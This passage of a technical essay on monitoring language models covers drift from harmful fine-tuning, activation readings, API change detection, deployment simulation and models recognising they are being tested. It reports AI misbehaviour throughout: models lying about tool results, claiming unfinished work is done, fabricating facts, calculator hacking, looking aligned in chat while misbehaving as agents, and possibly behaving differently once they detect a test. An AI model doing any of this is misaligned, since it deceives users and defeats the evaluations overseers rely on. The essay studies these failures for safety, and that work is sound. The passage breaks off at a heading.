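Kaplan also found that averaging over many dispositions can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower across seven dispositions combined, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main experiments because their scores had changed most, and wrote new questions for them so that a chance result in the preliminary run would not carry over.

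The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, so adding questions would improve precision far more than improving the classifier. Kaplan had one classifier score the same replies twice, so this figure doesn't include differences between judges. Messing compared different judges and found that differences involving them dominated the variance on a safety benchmark. A monitor that keeps one judge throughout is closer to Kaplan's case.

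The 3-point figure is still optimistic for monitoring over time, because readings of the same unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A null test within one session doesn't include that variation, and a customer who rents a model usually can't control the server.

### A change that disappears when the model reasons

The table shows self-interest drift relative to the version trained on correct advice. The last column shows how far a measurement of the model's internal state shifted, as a percentage of its shift at 100% harmful advice. The next part explains this measurement.

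| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen, internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, the 90% confidence interval for its change in alignment ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a drop of more than about 3 points is unlikely. With reasoning off, however, the same model was already 30 points less aligned at 75%.

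Its medical answers followed the same pattern. On questions it had not seen in training, the 75% version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The 42% figure is an underestimate, because the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. It flagged none of 200 correct answers as harmful, so dividing 42% by 0.77 corrects for the missed answers and gives about 55%.

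The size of the drop on self-interest is less certain than it appears in the table. Two later experiments remeasured the 75% version without reasoning and found drops of 21 and 23 points. The test would easily detect even the smallest of these drops.

A few sentences of reasoning removed most of the drift. When Kaplan cut the reasoning off after 256 tokens (word fragments), the drop at 75% harmful shrank from 21 points to 5. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the drop was 4 points, which was still detectable. In the main experiments, Kaplan had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which probably hid some of the drift.

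A ceiling effect can't be the main cause, although reasoning does push every version's score towards 100% and leave less room for differences. With reasoning off, the 75% version gave misaligned answers 43% of the time instead of 12%, which multiplies the odds by about five. If the odds had risen by the same factor with reasoning on, the score would have dropped by about 12 points, but it dropped by 1.2.

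The model also doesn't seem to have hidden harmful reasoning behind innocent answers. When 75% of the training examples were harmful, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies. Reasoning may reduce the drop because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. It may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training. Kaplan tried replacing the reasoning with filler, such as repeated dots. The drop at 75% was 23 points without reasoning, 15 with filler and 5 with real reasoning. This suggests that both explanations are partly right, but the benefit of filler was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would be a more direct test, but Kaplan has not run it.

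Operators often shorten a model's reasoning or turn it off to save money, and a test with reasoning on doesn't cover that use. Changing the reasoning setting should require a new check, as banking rules already require one when a bank extends a model beyond its original scope.

It is unknown whether larger models behave this way. An earlier experiment on the larger Qwen3-32B found misalignment with reasoning on, but only after training on entirely harmful data, which also caused drift in Kaplan's smaller model. Kaplan's study used only one training run for most doses, although a second run at 75% agreed with the first. The check on the classifier was also limited, because Kaplan labelled only 20 replies by hand and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

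Kaplan also introduced the drift deliberately and did not test a provider's update. A real update mixes many changes, some of which may improve the behaviour being measured. All the main experiments used chat questions, which can miss misbehaviour in other settings. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, but the model kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

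### Readings from inside the model

A developer can also look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Kaplan used a published method that first finds a direction $v$ in these numbers separating responses that show a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. It then measures how far the model has moved along that direction. If $h_i$ is the list of activations on prompt $i$, the reading over 115 prompts is

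$$r = \frac{1}{115}\sum_{i=1}^{115}\left(h_i^{\text{new}} - h_i^{\text{old}}\right)\cdot v.$$

Qwen's power-seeking reading rose steadily with the dose. At the 75% harmful dose, it had reached 71% of its full shift, as had self-interest drift with reasoning off. The internal reading therefore detected a change that the answers did not show when reasoning was on.

But fine-tuning on correct advice also shifted the power-seeking reading, even though the model's answers became no more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift caused by harmful content. A monitor that raised an alarm for any shift as large as the harmful one would therefore also raise it after ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan could separate the two effects only by training a matching version of the model on correct answers, which an operator who receives a finished update does not have.

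The readings are also noisy. Choosing different prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%, but two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. For power-seeking the difference was 16%, so the reading of 20% when a quarter of the training data was harmful is barely distinguishable from noise. Error bars based on the prompts alone therefore understate the uncertainty, as do error bars based on a single judge.

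Newer tools produce written descriptions, which are easier to read than a distance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. An accurate reconstruction means the description must have captured much of the information in the activations. They tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents equipped with the tool investigated it better than agents with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

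These tools need null tests as well. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* reports one in which researchers used the same tool to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested. The tool found such signs in 4% of the ordinary conversations used as controls. A 5% rate in an evaluation would therefore mean little without a large sample.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. This comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper also examines methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As with Qwen, the model's answers can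 look safe while its weights still contain what the tester was worried about.

Developers have a growing reason to improve internal readings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months, partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal readings, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Kaplan's results support this caution, since an internal reading can give a reason to investigate but can't by itself show that a change is harmful.

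### Detecting a replaced model from outside

Customers of a closed model can compare its answers over time, even though they can't read its activations. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had five OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured simple features of each text, such as length and emotional tone, and compared the distributions of these features using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions. To check for false alarms, they also compared two halves of each model's own texts, and the test detected no difference for any of the five models.

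One experiment replaced a small share of one model's texts with texts from its successor, as would happen if the provider switched models while a customer was collecting a sample. If the gap between the two models is $D$, replacing a share $\delta$ of the texts produces a gap of $\delta D$. On one feature, how improbable the text is under another language model, the gap between the complete collections was 0.365. Changing the share by 4 percentage points should therefore produce a gap of 0.015, which matches the measured value. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the detection threshold is about 0.013, so a 4-point change is detectable but a 1-point change is not.

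Word count worked best. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected a 3-point difference in 97% of comparisons, and with 22,000 it detected a 2-point difference in 84%. These rates are probably higher than a monitor would achieve. Each model had written only 22,000 texts in all, so two samples of that size must have shared most of their texts. A monitor would compare fresh samples, which differ more by chance. The models are also old, and OpenAI had withdrawn four of them by early 2024.

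Generating thousands of texts for every check is expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only a few very short answers, because they ask questions on which the model is almost exactly undecided. A language model gives each possible next token a score. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by $g$, it picks the leading one with probability

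$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose the scores are tied and an update moves them apart by 0.03. At a temperature of 1, the probability goes from 50% to 50.7%, and reliably detecting that would take about 70,000 answers before and after the update. At a temperature of 0.01, it goes from 50% to 95%, and about a dozen answers each time are enough. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to a model becomes easy to detect from tied prompts and nearly impossible to detect from others.

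The method finds tied prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This worked for roughly three-quarters of the commercial services tested. For each of five tied prompts, the method collects 50 reference answers and later compares three new answers with them.

Chauvin and colleagues average the distance between old and new answers over the five prompts and set a threshold for the average. Raising an alarm whenever one of the tied answers stops appearing would be simpler, but it would cause false alarms. If an unchanged model chooses evenly between two tokens, $n$ answers are all the same with probability $2^{1-n}$, which is 25% for three answers. For ten answers it is only 0.2%, but someone who checked one prompt every hour would still get about 17 false alarms a year.

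Researchers planted changes in nine open models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. Their detection method achieved an AUC of 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also used only the model's answers had an AUC of 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method's AUC was still 0.87 when the planted change was one training step on a single example.

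### Whether the change made the model worse

A single training step on one example is very unlikely to harm anyone. Chauvin and colleagues designed their method to detect any change, however small, and they note that new hardware or software settings can also affect a model's output. An alarm means the service has changed, possibly for the better.

Dima and colleagues acknowledge that merely detecting a change has limited value for many purposes and doesn't reveal its cause. One of their experiments shows how hard the cause can be to guess. They had Llama 3 70B write book reviews and added an instruction to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. It also fell, to 0.48, when the instruction said "brightest and happiest" instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected both changes in samples of 3,000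 reviews, but it would be hard to guess from a drop in sentiment that the second instruction used cheerful words.

Kaplan's experiment produced a similar signal. After fine-tuning, Qwen often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which the original model almost never did. The version trained on correct medical advice did this at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice did so on 40%. Counting these failures requires no judge and shows that somebody has altered the model, but it hardly distinguishes training on correct advice from training on harmful advice.

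Finding out whether a model has become worse still requires human labels or a judge. Both take more resources than running a detector, so a detector is useful for deciding when to use them. An operator who tracks a running average of errors can also use the detector's alarms to decide when to restart the average.

Because the detector is so sensitive, a negative result is also informative. If the tied prompts still give the same mix of answers, the provider probably hasn't changed the weights, and last month's validation still applies to the model in use. However, the operator has to send the same short prompts at the same settings every time. A provider could also make a change that doesn't affect the answers to any of these prompts, such as adding a filter for medical questions.

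## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against real use

Providers, unlike their customers, know in advance when they will replace a model, and they want to estimate before release how often the new one will misbehave in use. A bank answers a similar question about a credit model by testing it on representative held-out loans and later comparing its predictions with what the borrowers did.

Most safety tests of language models don't represent real use, because developers write the prompts themselves or choose them because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test uses prompts chosen that way. In its system card for GPT-5.4, a public safety report on the model, OpenAI warns that error rates on this test don't represent average use.

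Deployment simulation comes closer to what a bank does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed the openings of real ChatGPT conversations to a new model and later compared the results with the model's behaviour in real use.

### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
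2. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each kind, and measures the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

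The first four steps resemble a held-out test, and the fifth is back-testing. Because real users chose the subjects, the sample includes situations that no test writer thought of, in roughly the proportions found in real use. Models also judge these conversations to be tests about as rarely as they do real conversations, which the next section discusses.

The simulation does not exactly match a bank's test. The sampled conversations come from the old model's users and contain the old model's replies. The new model writes only one reply to each, so the simulation can't show how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

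The study also has no verified labels showing which replies contained misbehaviour. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies both before and after release, so the study tests whether OpenAI can predict what this grader will flag. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 replies regardless of which model wrote them, the forecast and the observed rate both include those errors, so they agree more closely than the true rates do.

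For misalignment, the grader also read the model's reasoning. For example, it counted a claim as fabricated only if the model had indicated in its reasoning that the claim was untrue. Such grading gets harder if models reason less openly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Results for four releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out corporate accounts, the Codex programming tool and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

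Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so the final forecasts were blind, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate. For disallowed content, OpenAI had Challenging Prompts results for 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

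Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. The simulation still looks better, but ten cases is a very small sample. Across all tracked behaviours with changes this large, including the dishonest ones, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

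The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

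Williams and colleagues tested this assumption formally as a rival forecast. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better than that of the old rates. These are some of the figures, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
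|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. Grouping the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be wrong for a behaviour that has changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours those will be. But only the simulation can predict a change, and it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

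The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. It was based on about three flagged replies out of roughly 200,000. At the true rate, about 70 would have been flagged, so sampling noise can't explain the error.

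Williams and colleagues estimated rates from Challenging Prompts by fitting a line for each behaviour through the results of three earlier releases. The simulation beat these estimates on six of nine behaviours. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers corrected a coding error in the Challenging Prompts estimates only after they had seen the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release had also scored better on average than Challenging Prompts, but not significantly.

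### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated service behaves differently from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast, and $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for the rate when it continues its own. Then

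$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{actual rate}}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}.$$

Changes in traffic accounted for forecast errors of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low, so differences in the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The two kinds of error can also cancel each other out, so a forecast may be accurate partly by luck.

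Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service's. They have since fixed this, but only new forecasts can show how much it helped.

The conversations also need to be recent. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions while it was in use. Still, the variation is a reason to sample from the last few weeks before a release instead of from the whole life of the old model, as this study did.

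### Simulating an agent's tools

The environment is a bigger problem for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job to read files, run programs and send network requests. The files and servers have changed by the time the developer runs the simulation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it might leak data or damage something, which is the kind of misbehaviour the developer is trying to forecast.

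Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' outputs. They gave it the original run to imitate, including any failed connections, and let it run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also search a database of past tool calls and their results, and had read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 then compared the real ending of a run with a simulated one and judged which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help for the tool simulator, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, with all of that help.

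This is encouraging, though GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and it may miss its own mistakes. A realistic run doesn't guarantee a realistic rate of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. That checks the environment but not the forecast for a new model. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5, which looked more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but doesn't compare them with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

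The researchers also used only runs for which they had the complete code. Many other agents work with systems that are harder to copy, such as a customer's email account.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

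The researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll, who included some additional models, found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

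An outsider can learn roughly which failures are common, but not much about whether one release is better than the next. Tests using WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though nothing like it occurs in the original conversations. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

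The dataset is weakest on agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to be working in the background, as for the others. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all misalignment, so a few behaviours with almost no cases probably inflate the 37-fold figure. Larger errors for these six behaviours are still plausible, because WildChat has little of the work in which they occur.

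Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge replies by 15 models from four companies. For 11 of the models, the resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll point out that ordinary failures such as overconfidence may drive Petri's overall scores too, so the match doesn't show that WildChat can measure high-stakes misbehaviour. They had no private data from the other companies to check the ranking against.

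### Failures too rare to appear

If $n$ independent conversations contain no failure, the true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero. The highest rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rate is therefore below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.003% for 100,000 WildChat conversations and 0.0015%, or 1 in 67,000, for 200,000 conversations, about the number that GPT-5.4 continued for its forecast. A service that handles a billion messages a day could stay below the second limit and still produce nearly 15,000 failures each day.

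A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing it would need 30 million conversations.

These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a fifth, the limit rises to $15/n$. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to detect, because nobody has described what the audit should look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. If so, they could probably rule out any new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic that was more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The evidence for this assumption is thin. The audit found calculator hacking when it was run retrospectively on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, but that behaviour was fairly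 common in that model.

### Looking where failures are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of labels. The operator sorts conversations into groups by risk, checks a larger share of the risky group, and then weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of all conversations.

Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a failure, and a cheap classifier puts 10,000 conversations in a high-risk group that includes 90 of the 100. The operator can afford to check 2,000 conversations. A random sample of that size would contain 0.2 failures on average. If the operator draws 1,000 from each group instead, the high-risk sample will contain about nine and the low-risk sample probably none. The estimate is

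$$0.01 \times \frac{9}{1000} + 0.99 \times \frac{0}{1000} = 0.009\%,$$

which is close to the true rate of 0.01%.

About once in a hundred attempts, one of the other ten failures will turn up in the low-risk sample. That failure then represents 990 conversations, which raises the estimate to about 0.11%. The estimates are right on average, but most are a little too low. The upper limit is also poor, because finding no failures in 1,000 low-risk conversations shows only that the rate there is below 0.3%, 30 times the true overall rate. To set a lower limit, the operator has to trust the classifier.

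Pinterest uses this principle every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples items with a probability that depends on their views and a risk score. A language model labels them, people check a random subset of the labels, and each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A less accurate risk score widens the error bars but does not bias the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest adding stratified sampling to deployment simulation but have not yet done so.

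A prompt that can cause a failure may do so only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

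To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with complying with harmful requests. They then sampled $k$ answers from the unsafe version and corrected for how much likelier it was to give each one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)},$$

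where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. An answer that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often counts for a hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures at all.

Their results also show that testing one wording of a question reveals little about how a model will respond to other wordings. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

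The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Pernice and Aranguri used a similar method on the small model Qwen 3 4B, mixing its output scores with those of a variant that had less safety training. This took 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Developers usually have such variants of their own models.

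Subset simulation, an older method, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate the probability of something that happens once in a million attempts, an analyst estimates six probabilities of about one in ten, each conditional on the one before, and multiplies them. The analyst needs a measure of how close a harmless case is to becoming a failure, which is hard to define for text. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to adapt the method to AI systems.

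### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer can also use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce unwanted behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour. This probability is informative even when no failure has occurred, since a prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

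They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$ once $n$ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, this means

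$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Making the set of prompts ten times larger reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, although none in the original test succeeded more than about once in 10,000.

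Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would fall within it if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

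Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues avoid this by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They forecast the worst case among new prompts accurately, but they had split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random between the prompts used to make the forecast and those used to test it, so the new prompts were similar to the old ones.

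Ten scores are also few to base a forecast on, and they may not be extreme enough for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated to a set more than 1,000 times as large as the test set, but going from 100,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating to a set 10,000 times as large.

### Abilities that old conversations never exercise

Stratified sampling gives more weight to rare conversations in the existing traffic, and extrapolation assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Neither can cover a use that is missing from the existing traffic. Users of a model that loses track after an hour don't ask it to work unsupervised for three days. If its successor can do this, no old conversation shows what happens on the third day, so an analyst has no relevant data to reweight. Reweighting loan data fails in the same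 way when new kinds of applicants appear.

People may also deliberately use a new model differently. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution of prompts, but they note that attackers may adapt to each model. A failure that was rare in last month's traffic can then become common. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason for estimating very small probabilities.

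OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, staff saw new failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. A small trial like this provides the conversations needed to simulate wider use, but it exposes the first users to failures that no one has yet forecast.

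## When the model can tell that it is being tested

A replayed conversation predicts real behaviour only if the model treats it like a live one. People validating older models, such as credit models, didn't have to state this assumption because those models can't respond to being tested. But a language model's input often contains signs of where it came from. An exam-style question or a tool that returns suspiciously convenient results can reveal a test, and the model may then act differently.

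Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### How far apart test and real behaviour can be

Write $P$ for the distribution of test inputs, $Q$ for the distribution of real inputs, and $b(x)$ for the probability that the model shows some behaviour, such as lying about a tool, on input $x$. The behaviour's rate in real use minus its rate in tests is

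$$\sum_x b(x)\,\bigl(Q(x) - P(x)\bigr).$$

Since $b(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model always shows the behaviour on inputs that are more common in real use and never shows it on the others. The sum then equals $d$, the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The same argument works with the signs reversed, so the two rates can differ by at most $d$.

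Nobody can calculate $d$ directly for text, but a detector gives a lower bound. Suppose a detector labels inputs as "test" or "real". Giving the label "test" is itself a behaviour. Its rate on tests is the detector's true positive rate (TPR) and its rate on real inputs is the false positive rate (FPR), so

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le d.$$

All of this also holds for the sepsis model, whose patients differed between hospitals. But that model would reach the limit only if its mistakes happened to fall on exactly the patients missing from the test data. A model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response can get close to the limit without that coincidence. For this kind of model, differences unrelated to the task, such as a file name, also matter.

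### OpenAI's measurements

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. It mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The two rates differ by at least 93.5 percentage points, so $d$ is at least 0.935.

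A model that misbehaved whenever this detector labeled its input "real" would misbehave in about 95% of real conversations and in at most 1.1% of the tests. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 does this. Much of the distance between the tests and real conversations comes from subject matter, since few people ask a chatbot competition mathematics questions. The detector's reasoning mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The bound shows that these tests can't guarantee anything about real use by sampling alone, however many cases they contain.

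The same detector was also run on simulated deployments, in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies in its own past conversations. The share of simulated conversations it flagged was within a factor of 2.6 of the share of real ones, so at most 14%. The TPR therefore exceeds the FPR by at most 8.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the simulation lacks the obvious cues, but it doesn't show that $d$ is small, because the detector gives only a lower bound on $d$. A detector that guessed at random would give a bound of zero for any two distributions.

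Li and colleagues show that a detector can badly underestimate the distance. They gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks, one of programming problems and one of professional tasks, and asked it several questions about each transcript. The model flagged at most 5% of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the interaction came from. A researcher who asked only about motivation would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise these benchmarks.

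The simulation may also contain a cue that this comparison left out. GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but in a real forecast the new model reads replies written by its predecessor. Li and colleagues found that a conversation's author affects how real it looks. All six models they used as judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and differences between authors remained after another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A developer should therefore repeat OpenAI's comparison with a new model continuing an old model's conversations, and try more than one detector.

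### Recognising, saying and acting

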